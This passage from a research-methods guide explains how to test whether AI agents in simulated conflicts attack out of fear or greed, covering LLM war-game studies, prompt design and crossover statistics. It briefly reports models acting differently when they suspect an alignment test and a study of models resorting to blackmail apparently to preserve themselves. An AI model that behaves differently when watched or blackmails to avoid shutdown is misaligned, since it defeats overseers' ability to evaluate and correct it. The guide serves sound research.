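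Retaliation may be real even if an agent responds to a gift as if it were an attack. Under grim trigger, a player may punish any departure from the agreed path, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. So Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the response made attacking unprofitable. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But the best possible plan against the same frozen partner, which took its reactions into account and which the agents had never tried, raised profits by 17.5% on average.

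Other researchers still think that some learned punishments are real. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the rules that Q-learners converge on as an implicit code, with one path for cooperation and a punishment path for each player that deviates. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural-network agents that set continuous prices and found that learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of cases. Q-learners passed that kind of test much more often, so Frick's result alone does not rule out a better strategy against these agents. It does suggest that whether punishments are real may vary by algorithm and even by run, so an experimenter should test each trained pair.

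In the crossover experiment, the program should force a strike, a gift and a meaningless move such as a step sideways, each from the same starting position. The opponent's response to the strike counts as retaliation only to the extent that it exceeds its responses to the other two moves. The opponent should have encountered all three moves regularly in training.

### Placebos

A placebo shows how much apparent retaliation occurs when nothing could have provoked it. The easiest version to run uses untrained agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled agents' tables with random values and forced a price cut. These pairs returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, against 99% for trained pairs. They took longer, 14 steps against five, but most of what looked like forgiveness occurred without training.

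Trained agents can also punish without responding to their partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that pricing algorithms can learn reward and punishment patterns that respond to their own past prices, not to the rival's actions. An experimenter can check for this by feeding a frozen opponent a recording of the defender's moves from a different episode. If the opponent attacks at the same points as before, its attacks are not responses to the defender.

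The placebo most relevant to misreading replaces the defender's strikes with storms. The program records when the defender struck in one set of runs, then destroys the same goods at the same times in another set, where the defender is present but its weapons are disabled. Both types of opponent need to encounter storms and disabled defenders during training, with a signal that identifies them. A storm has no aims and a disabled defender poses no threat, so the opponent has no hostility to overestimate. If the disabled defender also holds nothing worth taking, a greedy opponent has no reason to test its resolve.

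A security-seeking opponent's attack rate after a storm shows how much of its shooting is a habit that follows any loss. If it attacks more often after real strikes, only that difference, averaged over separately trained pairs, could come from what it believes about the defender.

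## Running the test with language-model agents

A language model's weights do not change during a game, so two language-model agents cannot start a feud by training on each other's random moves. However, their earlier training can confound the test. A model's training data covers the Cuban missile crisis and the prisoner's dilemma, and its developers have trained it to avoid doing harm. Either influence can determine whether it attacks, regardless of how it interprets the defender.

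Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. In each run, a single model played eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models tested escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 12 newer models. Rivera's team scored each action from −2 for a peaceful move to 60 for a nuclear one. The total measures how far a nation escalated, but not whether it acted from fear or greed.

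### When every agent is greedy

The repeated security dilemma in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closer to a controlled test. The experiment covered 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four treatments. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing when the game would end, and 65% of games ended in war. The share was 81.3% with three agents, 100% when two agents knew the game had ten periods, and 42.5% when two agents could send public messages. The table gives the rates by model, calculated from the reported differences between treatments.

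| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The baseline attack rate averaged 65% across models, but no model was near that average. GPT-5 almost always attacked, so a frightening defender could hardly have made it attack more often. A reassuring defender could not have lowered Sonnet's attack rate, which was already zero.

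The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, so every agent was greedy by construction and the game could not produce a spiral failure. Yet the agents often gave defensive reasons for attacking. GPT-5 wrote in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". With these payoffs, greed and fear are both reasons to attack, so the choice does not show which one mattered.

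The agents also had nothing to misread. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, before either side had made a move, and the first attack ended the game. In the messaging treatment, 33 of the 34 wars also began in the first period, and agents could not read any messages until the second. The drop in first-period wars from 51 to 33 therefore happened before any agent had received a message. Being told that they could talk seems to have made the agents less likely to attack, but the experiment provides little evidence about how they respond to reassurance itself.

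The prompt also did not specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. Sonnet treated them as cumulative and described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for one good result. GPT-5 often reasoned as if only the current period counted. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore come from different readings of the rules.

### Nuclear crises with private accidents

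*AI Arms and Influence* gives a much richer record, because in its 21 games each side responded to the other over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. In every turn, each model did the following:

1. It assessed the situation, its own judgement and the other side's credibility.
2. It forecast the other side's next action.
3. It announced an intended action and then privately chose a real one, which could be different.

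Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw a verbal description of each action. The researcher gave each action a hidden value between −95 and 1,000 and used these values to measure how far off the forecasts were.

| Model | Average size of the miss | Average direction | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
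| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much, but these scores don't show that Gemini is prone to spiral failures and GPT-5.2 to deterrence failures. Neighbouring actions are about 10 points apart in conventional war and up to 150 points apart in nuclear war, so a few nuclear turns can dominate an average. More importantly, a model may predict that its rival will escalate because it thinks the rival is hostile or because it thinks the rival will resist pressure, and a single forecast of the next action can't distinguish between the two.

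The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and told only that model about the change. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

Whether this is an attribution error, as the researcher calls it, depends on how often the rival deliberately goes beyond its announced action. Suppose a rival does this in 60% of turns, as Claude did at the highest levels of escalation, and accidents push up one in ten of its other actions. Then only about 6% of its unannounced escalations are accidents, and suspecting intent is reasonable. If the rival deliberately goes beyond its announced action in only 10% of turns, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, about 47% are accidents,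 and a model that never considers an accident is making a mistake.

One game looks much like a deterrence failure. With one turn left before a deadline, Claude was far ahead and wrote that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat "suggests their resolve may be cracking". Claude underestimated its rival, forecasting a nuclear demonstration, valued at 250. GPT-5.2 instead chose a strategic nuclear threat, valued at 850, and won. We can't tell whether GPT-5.2's earlier restraint caused Claude to press its advantage, because Claude never played the same position against a rival that had been firm.

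Claude also recognised spirals. In one crisis it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered an expanded nuclear campaign, because it thought backing down would invite more pressure. We therefore can't identify the cause of a conflict, or even predict a model's next move, from the word "spiral" in its reasoning.

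The simulation has no conciliatory arm because no model made a concession in any game. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions taken.

The prompts also fixed much of what a crossover experiment needs to vary or measure. State A was always the aggressor, and its briefing described its rival's tolerance for risk as dangerously high. One scenario told each side that the other was preparing a massive first strike, so a model that feared its rival in that scenario was only believing its instructions. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes from those without. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with deadlines, but the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline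 from that of the story.

### How much the wording can do

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's choices depend on the question. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose whether to advise a state to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

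All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Changing the name of the state also changed the answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cite them. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

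Elbaum and Panter rebuilt Rivera's war game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The model's average escalation score fell by 28% when they asked it to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted responses, and by 57% when they asked for thoughts about de-escalation. The score also fell by 48% when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 1 to 0.01. Each condition had only ten runs.

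In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Escalatory actions, such as military posturing and economic pressure, made up 10.7% of choices in the baseline. The rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt stressed possible American coercion but was 10.9% when it stressed international law and self-determination.

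The coercion framing could have encouraged the player in the American role to grab territory and the player in the Danish role to defend it. The overall rate combines all six roles, so it doesn't distinguish these effects. The researchers classified 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as coming from a mock program that stood in for the models, but the published English rates include them. They classified none of the Danish or Chinese games as real, so those games provide no evidence about the effect of language. However, according to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

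A language model learns of a defender's firm posture from a few sentences of text. If a few other sentences can halve or double the rate of escalation, a difference between a firm and a conciliatory defender in one prompt could easily come from how the experimenter worded their descriptions.

### Giving the opponent its aims

A crossover experiment with language models can use the two opponent types from the worked example. The simplest way to set the opponents' aims is with a table of points, here the earlier payoffs multiplied by 100. Each opponent sees only its own column.

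| Outcome for the opponent | Security-seeking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back and the defender leaves it alone | 100 | 100 |
| It attacks and the defender gives way | 50 | 150 |
| It attacks and the defender resists | −50 | −50 |
| It holds back and the defender strikes | −400 | −50 |

The prompt should say how many decisions the game has, whether points add up, and that the opponent's only goal is to score as many points as it can.

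The alternative is to describe the aims in words. The prompt for a security-seeking opponent might read, "You have all the land you need, and losing any of it would ruin you." The prompt for a greedy one might read, "You want more land than you have, and you could cope with losing some." Neither should mention how dangerous the neighbour is or how the opponent feels about the neighbour. Telling the opponent to be afraid would attribute hostility to the neighbour in the prompt itself, as the briefings in *AI Arms and Influence* did.

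A model may treat points as an arithmetic exercise and a verbal description as a role to play, so that a "ruined" farmer strikes because frightened characters in stories do. The experimenter should therefore run one version with points alone and another with words alone. If the crossover appears in both, neither habit is likely to explain it.

### Scripting the defender

The defender should be a short program, because a language model might never concede. The program first makes one of three moves, which the opponent sees before it can attack:

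- firm: "Your neighbour has put guards on its land and says it will fight anyone who enters."
- conciliatory: "Your neighbour has dropped its claim to the strip between you and says it wants no quarrel."
- neutral: "Your neighbour has repaired the roof of its barn and says it will plant beans this year."

The three sentences are about equally long, and the neutral one carries no information about conflict. Whichever sentence is used, the program never strikes first and resists seven attacks in ten. The points table shows that neither the strip nor the guards affect the payoffs.

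The opponent then decides once whether to enter the neighbour's land and take its harvest or stay out. With only one decision, it has no later rounds to reason backward from. Once this version works, a longer one can add retaliation and recovery, with a fixed chance that the game ends after each round.

In the correct-beliefs arm, the experimenter should ask a copy of the agent to repeat the defender's true chances of striking and resisting, to check that the agent has taken them in.

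A choice between two moves may be too narrow. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with the option "None of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. In the arms-control scenarios, all 14 responses that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. A pilot with the same extra option would show whether opponents propose other moves, such as staying out but posting their own guards. If many propose the same move, the main experiment should offer it, at the same cost to both types.

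### Names, stories and paraphrases

The two leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* were a young, Harvard-educated president and an older party leader of humble origins. A model trained on Cold War histories could easily recognise them as Kennedy and Khrushchev. The researcher argues that this history did not determine the models' choices, because different models behaved very differently in the same roles, but it could still have influenced each model differently.

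One way to stop models from recalling how a crisis ended is to use events that are still unfolding. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did this with that year's Middle East conflict and restricted models to what was known at each moment. For a crossover experiment, an invented story is easier. It should have no real states, no leaders and no nuclear weapons.

Removing all meaning would go too far, because if the moves are called X and Y and the defender's posture is a letter, the opponent has no guards to fear or concession to despise. A good compromise is to use two everyday stories, such as the neighbouring farms and a pair of shops that share a warehouse. In the warehouse story, the firm shop locks its shelves and threatens to fight for them, and the conciliatory one gives up a shelf that neither shop uses.

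The experimenter should write several paraphrases of each story before the first run and use every paraphrase in every condition. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* used one wording per treatment. It argues that nobody can sample from all possible prompts, and that the treatments changed war rates in the same direction for nearly every model. This is a fair reason not to require that a result hold for every wording. But a crossover is a claim about direction, and eight paraphrases are enough to show whether the direction stays the same under ordinary changes of wording.

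Each name should belong to the defender in half of the games and to the opponent in the other half. The program should also shuffle the order in which it lists the moves, because models can favour a move for its position in the list. In one two-option part of the nuclear benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65% of the time.

A separate experiment reverses the roles, so the language model chooses the defender's posture and a script plays the opponent. It would show whether models avoid concessions in a story about farms, as they did in a simulated nuclear crisis.

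### Runs, models and forecasts

Two opponent types, three postures, and beliefs either corrected or left alone give 12 conditions. Running each combination of eight paraphrases and two name assignments ten times gives 160 games per condition, or 1,920 per model. Half of the paraphrases can use the farm story and half the warehouse story. At one decision per game, six models would need fewer than 12,000 decisions, compared with 380,000 responses in the nuclear benchmark.

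The experimenter should analyse each model separately before combining results. Some models, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet in the repeated security dilemma, nearly always or never attacked, which leaves no room for the defender's posture to change their behaviour. A pilot with the neutral defender can find payoffs at which each model attacks some of the time. The experimenter must choose these payoffs before looking at games with a firm or conciliatory defender, and should keep the temperature the same throughout.

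In a random half of the games, the opponent must forecast how likely the defender is to strike and to resist before it makes its move. In the other half, the opponent moves without forecasting, and the program puts the same questions to a copy of it that is then discarded. The games are split this way because Elbaum and Panter found that asking their model to think about risk made it much less aggressive. If forecasting changes the attack rates, the games without it are the better guide to what agents do when nobody asks them to reflect.

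Failed calls need their own category. When a model failed to answer in Adl and Williams' simulation, the program entered a cooperative offer on its behalf. This inflated the amount of cooperation, and the researchers had to exclude those games from one of their analyses. Refusals to play should be recorded separately from failed calls, because a refusal is the model's own behavior, and a greedy opponent may refuse more often than a security-seeking one. The log should also mark every game in which a mock program replaced the model.

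### Models that ignore their aims

A model can accept the aims it is given but act on different ones. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often put avoiding escalation ahead of winning, even when it was losing and had written that its rival was exploiting its restraint. The researcher suspects that this comes from training on human feedback but could not test that explanation. GPT-5.2 also became far more aggressive under a deadline, so an opponent's apparent type can change with the situation.

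The four type checks described earlier for learning agents also work here, with the same stories and time limits as the main games. If a model given greedy aims never robs anyone, its restraint toward a firm defender is not evidence that firmness deters.

Another possible check is to infer a model's aims from its choices. Adl and Williams assumed that a model more often chooses actions that it values more, and searched for the weights on its own gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and honesty that best explained its choices. But when they tested the method on simulated data with known weights, the typical errors were 56% to 106% of the range of the true values, so they trust only the signs of the weights and the rankings of the models. The method could show that a supposedly greedy opponent puts little weight on its own gain compared with another model, but it can't confirm that the opponent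 is acting on a particular *g* or *l*.

### Models that recite theory

When agents in the repeated security dilemma knew that the game had ten periods, they often worked backward from the end. In the last period there is no future to protect, so each should attack. Knowing this, each should also attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Gemini wrote that it would "use backward induction". In all, 60 of the 80 games ended in war in the first period. Even Sonnet, which had stayed at peace in every baseline game, went to war in all 20 of its games.

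This reasoning is sound for agents with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but it fails for security-seeking ones. A security-seeking agent that expects its neighbour to stay peaceful does best by staying peaceful too, even in the last period. To test whether a security-seeking opponent makes this mistake, the experimenter can give it a known last period and a neighbour it knows to be harmless. If the opponent attacks anyway and cites the last period, it is applying prisoner's dilemma reasoning to a game with different payoffs.

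Models can also recognise what the experiment is about, as Claude did when it wrote of a "classic security dilemma spiral". A model that recognises the textbook case may give the textbook answer instead of striking an armed neighbour out of fear. After each game, the program can ask a copy of the agent whether the situation resembles anything it has read about. If the crossover is much weaker among paraphrases that models often recognise, the experimenter should rewrite them and run the experiment again.

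### Models that suspect a test

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether its conduct fits its developers' intentions, has a reason to hold back regardless of what the defender does.

Suspicion of a test would distort the results most if it affected one type of opponent more than the other. A prompt that tells a model to want its neighbour's land looks much more like a safety test than one that tells it to protect its own. Suppose greedy opponents would normally attack a conciliatory defender in 60% of games and a firm one in 20%. If two thirds of them suspect a test and therefore never attack, the rates fall to 20% and about 7%, and the difference shrinks from 40 points to 13. Security-seeking opponents that suspected nothing would still attack the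 firm defender as often as before. The results would suggest that language models are prone to spiral failures and largely immune to deterrence failures, even though the greedy opponents had held back only because they suspected a test.

The program should therefore ask a copy of each agent, after its decision, what it thinks the exercise is for. The experimenter can compare the answers across the 12 conditions and search the agents' written reasoning for mentions of tests and evaluations. The experimenter should keep every game, including the suspicious ones. If greedy prompts raise suspicion, dropping those games would leave an unusual group of greedy opponents, and comparing them with the security-seeking ones would no longer be fair. Making the greedy role more ordinary would make the test less obvious. For example, the opponent could be a shop that wants more shelf space instead of a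 state that wants its neighbour's territory.

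## Analysing the results and assigning each conflict a cause

An experiment with learning agents or language models produces a conflict rate for each condition and a log of every conflict. The rates can show that firmness affects the two types of opponent in opposite ways. To find out why a particular conflict happened, the experimenter has to replay that run with something changed.

### Choices to make before seeing the attack rates

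Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends writing down a hypothesis that the data could contradict and choosing one main measure in advance. Here the hypothesis is the crossover, and the main measure could be the share of runs in which the opponent deliberately attacks at least once.

A careless definition of conflict can hide a crossover. If every opponent fires a stray shot in 1% of steps, a 100-step episode has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Counting any shot as a conflict would then shrink a true difference of 40 percentage points between two postures' conflict rates to about 15.

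The definition should also cover who attacked. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, both agents attacked in the same period in 27 of the 52 baseline wars. In each of those wars, one agent may have attacked out of fear and the other out of temptation. The basic design avoids this problem because the defender never attacks first.

The experimenter should next review the manipulation checks. If a whole condition fails, for example because the firm posture did not change what opponents expected, the experimenter should redesign it. If only some runs fail, the experimenter should keep them in the analysis. Dropping the runs in which firmness raised no suspicion would leave only easily alarmed opponents in the firm condition and make firmness look more provocative than it is.

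### Estimating the crossover

The following data set is invented. Each combination of opponent and posture has 100 independent runs, and each run either ends in conflict or does not.

| Opponent | Firm defender | Conciliatory defender | Effect of firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Greedy | 25% | 70% | −45 points |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects: 0.40 − (−0.45) = 0.85. Its *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, combines the variation in all four rates. With *n* runs per cell, it is

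√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.3) / *n*]

This comes to 0.09 with 100 runs per cell and 0.20 with 20.

A large interaction does not establish a crossover. Suppose firmness raised conflict from 10% to 90% with security-seeking opponents and lowered it from 55% to 50% with greedy ones. The interaction would again be 0.85, but the five-point drop would have a standard error of seven points, so it could easily be due to chance.

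Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend a test for effects that go in opposite directions. The test requires the two estimates to have opposite signs and each to be more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. If the true effects had the same sign, at least one estimate would have to land that far on the wrong side of zero, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the invented data, the effects are 6.3 and 7.1 standard errors from zero with 100 runs per cell, and 2.8 and 3.2 with 20 runs.

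The statistics blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. Effects of +20 and +15 points can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even though they are nearly the same size.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, in a balanced design, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (the average effect of one factor), so an interaction half as large as the main effect needs a sample 16 times as big. A crossover, where one factor reverses the effect of the other, is the easiest kind of interaction to detect, because the two opposite effects add up instead of partly cancelling. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, report that typical psychology studies would need an estimated 256 participants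 to detect an interaction in which the effect reverses, 1,024 if it disappears and 5,575 if it only weakens.

If the true rates matched the invented ones, an experiment with 20 runs per cell would pass the test of opposite signs about 83% of the time. If firmness moved each rate by only 20 points (from 30% to 50% with security-seeking opponents and from 55% to 35% with greedy ones), the experiment would pass about 14% of the time with 20 runs per cell and about 81% with 100. A pilot can suggest which case is closer to the truth. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to use such estimates to choose the number of training runs in reinforcement learning.

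### Counting training seeds instead of episodes

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and each training run with a new seed produces a different agent. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 opponents from 100 seeds for one cell, freezes them and plays 50 episodes with each. The 5,000 episodes are not independent observations, because an opponent that attacks in one episode will probably attack in the next.

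The *within-seed correlation*, ρ, measures how similar two episodes from the same seed are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than episodes from different seeds and 1 if they always end the same way. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the number of episodes by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of episodes per seed. With ρ = 0.3 and *m* = 50, the divisor is 1 + 0.3 × 49 = 15.7, so the 5,000 episodes give about as much information as 318 independent ones.

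| How the experimenter counts | Observations per cell | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| One episode per seed | 100 | 0.09 |
| 50 episodes per seed, corrected | 318 | 0.05 |
| 50 episodes per seed, treated as independent | 5,000 | 0.013 |

An interaction of 0.04 would be three standard errors from zero with the uncorrected standard error, but less than one with the corrected one. Playing 500 episodes per seed would raise the effective sample size only from 318 to 332, while training another 100 opponents would double it.

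The simplest safe method is to reduce each seed to one number. If each opponent plays against both postures, that number is the opponent's conflict rate against the firm defender minus its rate against the conciliatory one. The experimenter then compares these differences across seeds. The matched runs should also use the same map and apple growth. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends giving each component its own random number stream. If the components shared one stream, a firm defender that drew extra random numbers while building a wall would change where the apples grow.

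Results from only a few random seeds can be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A test across the whole of training found a statistically significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.0016).

For language models, the clusters are paraphrases. The design described earlier has 160 games per condition, 20 for each of eight paraphrases. If the correlation within a paraphrase is 0.2, those games carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors, but *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for these methods at about 50 clusters. With only eight, the experimenter can instead calculate the interaction separately for each paraphrase. If there were no real interaction and each paraphrase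 were equally likely to err in either direction, all eight would be positive in about one experiment in 256.

Text analysis needs the same care, because longer games produce more text. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* calculated war rates per game but analysed agents' private reasoning per entry. In the baseline, 50.8% of entries argued for trying cooperation and 27.9% for a precautionary strike, although 65% of games ended in war. A game that ended in the first period produced two entries and a fully peaceful one produced 20, so the 28 peaceful games supplied about 84% of the entries.

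### What the average hides

In the invented data, if half of the opponents are security-seeking and half are greedy, the overall conflict rate is 42.5% with a firm defender and 45% with a conciliatory one, so the two effects almost cancel.

When a share *w* of the opponents is security-seeking, the average effect of firmness on conflict is 0.85*w* − 0.45, which is zero at *w* = 0.53. Firmness appears to raise conflict by 23 points when 80% of opponents are security-seeking and to lower it by 28 points when 20% are. Two laboratories that test the same agents in different proportions could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

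Opponents assumed to be of one type can also be a mixture, because some trained with greedy rewards may turn out cautious. If the average difference is near zero but the differences for individual seeds form two groups, one well above zero and one well below, the cell probably contains two kinds of opponent.

### Testing whether beliefs carry the effect

A crossover shows that posture changed behaviour, but the reason could be something other than the opponent's beliefs, such as the protection a wall provides. If posture changes behaviour by changing beliefs, the beliefs *mediate* the effect. Measuring beliefs and finding that suspicious opponents attack more would not establish mediation, because something else could cause both the suspicion and the attacks.

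Such a correlation is weak evidence because the experimenter did not assign the beliefs. An opponent that suffered many accidental strikes during training may expect more strikes and also shoot out of habit. Its suspicion and its attacks would then be correlated even if suspicion caused none of the attacks. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, showed that researchers who randomise only the treatment cannot tell even whether the effect through the intermediate step is positive or negative, unless they add assumptions that the design does not guarantee.

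Even if experiments show separately that posture changes beliefs and that beliefs change attacks, posture may not cause any attacks by changing beliefs. Suppose firmness makes half of the opponents suspicious, but those opponents never attack. The other half would attack if suspicious, but firmness does not affect their beliefs. On average, firmness raises suspicion and suspicion raises attacks, yet no attack happens because firmness raised suspicion.

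The experimenter therefore has to randomise the beliefs as well as the posture, which the correct-beliefs arm does one belief at a time. The numbers below extend the invented data set.

| Opponent | What the program tells it | Firm | Conciliatory | Effect of firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Nothing | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| Security-seeking | The defender never strikes first | 22% | 18% | +4 |
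| Security-seeking | The defender resists 7 times in 10 | 58% | 17% | +41 |
| Greedy | Nothing | 25% | 70% | −45 |
| Greedy | The defender never strikes first | 26% | 69% | −43 |
| Greedy | The defender resists 7 times in 10 | 22% | 27% | −5 |

Correcting attributed hostility removes 36 of the 40 points for the security-seeking opponent, and correcting perceived resolve removes 40 of the 45 for the greedy one. These reductions are strong evidence that beliefs matter, but they do not measure exactly how much of the effect passes through beliefs. A belief may also have more influence under one posture than under the other.

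The comparison assumes that a belief supplied by the program works like one the agent formed itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to test this assumption in *Thought Branches*. They studied language models that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, apparently to preserve themselves. They regenerated the models' written reasoning from different points to see which sentences affected the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. Inserting sentences the researchers had written to discourage blackmail also did little, while sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated in context had much larger effects.

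To test whether believing the defender is harmless changes a model's behaviour, it is better to state that fact in the prompt before the reasoning starts, or to regenerate the reasoning and keep the versions in which the model reaches that judgement itself. If an experimenter instead splices "the defender is harmless" into the model's reasoning and nothing changes, this does not prove that the belief is irrelevant. Models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so an experimenter who removes a belief from the reasoning also has to check that it stays out.

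### When the interaction is close to zero

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no crossover or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Krishnamachari addresses this by deciding beforehand how small a difference must be to count as none, then checking whether the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, falls within that margin.

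Suppose the margin is 0.25 either way and the estimated interaction is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.20, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.44, so the result is largely inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.09, it runs from −0.13 to 0.23, and the experimenter can say that any interaction is small under these conditions.

How to interpret a well-supported null result depends on the manipulation checks. If the posture did not change the opponents' beliefs, the experiment tested neither failure. If beliefs changed but attacks did not, the payoffs may have made one action better whatever the opponents believed. Conflict rates near 0% or 100% in every cell are often a sign of this. If beliefs changed, the payoffs allowed the best action to change with them, and conflict rates could have risen or fallen, the null result is good evidence that these opponents do not act on their beliefs in the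 predicted way.

### Replaying a single conflict

Security-seeking opponents end up in conflict in 60 of every 100 runs against the firm defender and in 20 of every 100 against the conciliatory one. If firmness never prevents a conflict with such opponents, about 20 of the 60 conflicts would also have happened with the conciliatory defender, but the rates do not show which ones.

*Counterfactual replay* can help identify a conflict's cause. The program saves the complete state of the run, including the map, each agent's memory or text, and the random number streams. The experimenter restarts from just before the conflict, changes only the posture or only one belief, and checks whether the opponent still attacks.

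Because agents often act partly at random, a single replay is weak evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns each version many times, including a baseline in which nothing changes except that the agent decides again. The baseline matters especially for language models accessed over the internet, which can give different answers to the same input even when the temperature is zero. The following invented example uses 100 replays per version of a conflict in which a security-seeking opponent attacked a firm defender.

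| Change | Replays in which the opponent attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Defender's posture is neutral | 24% |
| Opponent learns that the defender never strikes first | 19% |
| Opponent learns that the defender resists 7 times in 10 | 78% |

This attack depended on the firm posture and on the expectation of a first strike, so it was a spiral failure.

*CausalFlow* (2026), another method for tracing failures, counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. When agents act at random, this rule counts too many steps as causes. In the example, 19% of unchanged replays are peaceful, so five replacements with no effect would still produce at least one peaceful run 65% of the time.

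The experimenter must also choose the restart point carefully. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that a failure may be decided before the step at which it becomes visible. For example, an opponent may commit to an attack when it sees the watchtower but fire only 30 steps later. Restarting too early, however, can make an irrelevant step seem to matter, because every later decision happens again too. Shah's rule is to look for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. For changes of belief, the experimenter should restart just before that step. For changes of posture, the restart has to come before the opponent first sees the posture, or its memory will contradict what it now observes.

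A change of posture can also prevent a conflict without changing the opponent's mind. For instance, removing a wall may let the opponent reach the shared orchard, so that it has no reason to raid. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to separate effects that pass through agents' later actions from those that pass through the environment. In a simulated hospital case, it estimated that a different treatment at one step would have saved the patient with 82% probability. About 46% of that effect came through changes in the later actions of the clinician and an AI assistant, and the rest through the patient's condition. In a conflict, the corresponding split is between the agents' responses and the changed map.

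The program can supply beliefs to a reinforcement-learning opponent through extra inputs, as it does with intended moves. Here, those inputs give the defender's true rates of striking and resisting. Asking a language model to read the log and name the cause is a poor substitute for replay. Shah reports that the best language-model judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

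### Assigning the cause

The experimenter should set the thresholds in advance, for example by counting a change as stopping an attack if the attack occurs at most half as often as in the unchanged replays.

| Cause | Changes that stop the attack | What else should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral failure | A neutral posture; correcting the expected strike but not the expected resistance | The opponent is security-seeking and the defender is harmless |
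| Deterrence failure | A neutral posture; correcting the expected resistance but not the expected strike | The opponent is greedy and has underestimated the defender |
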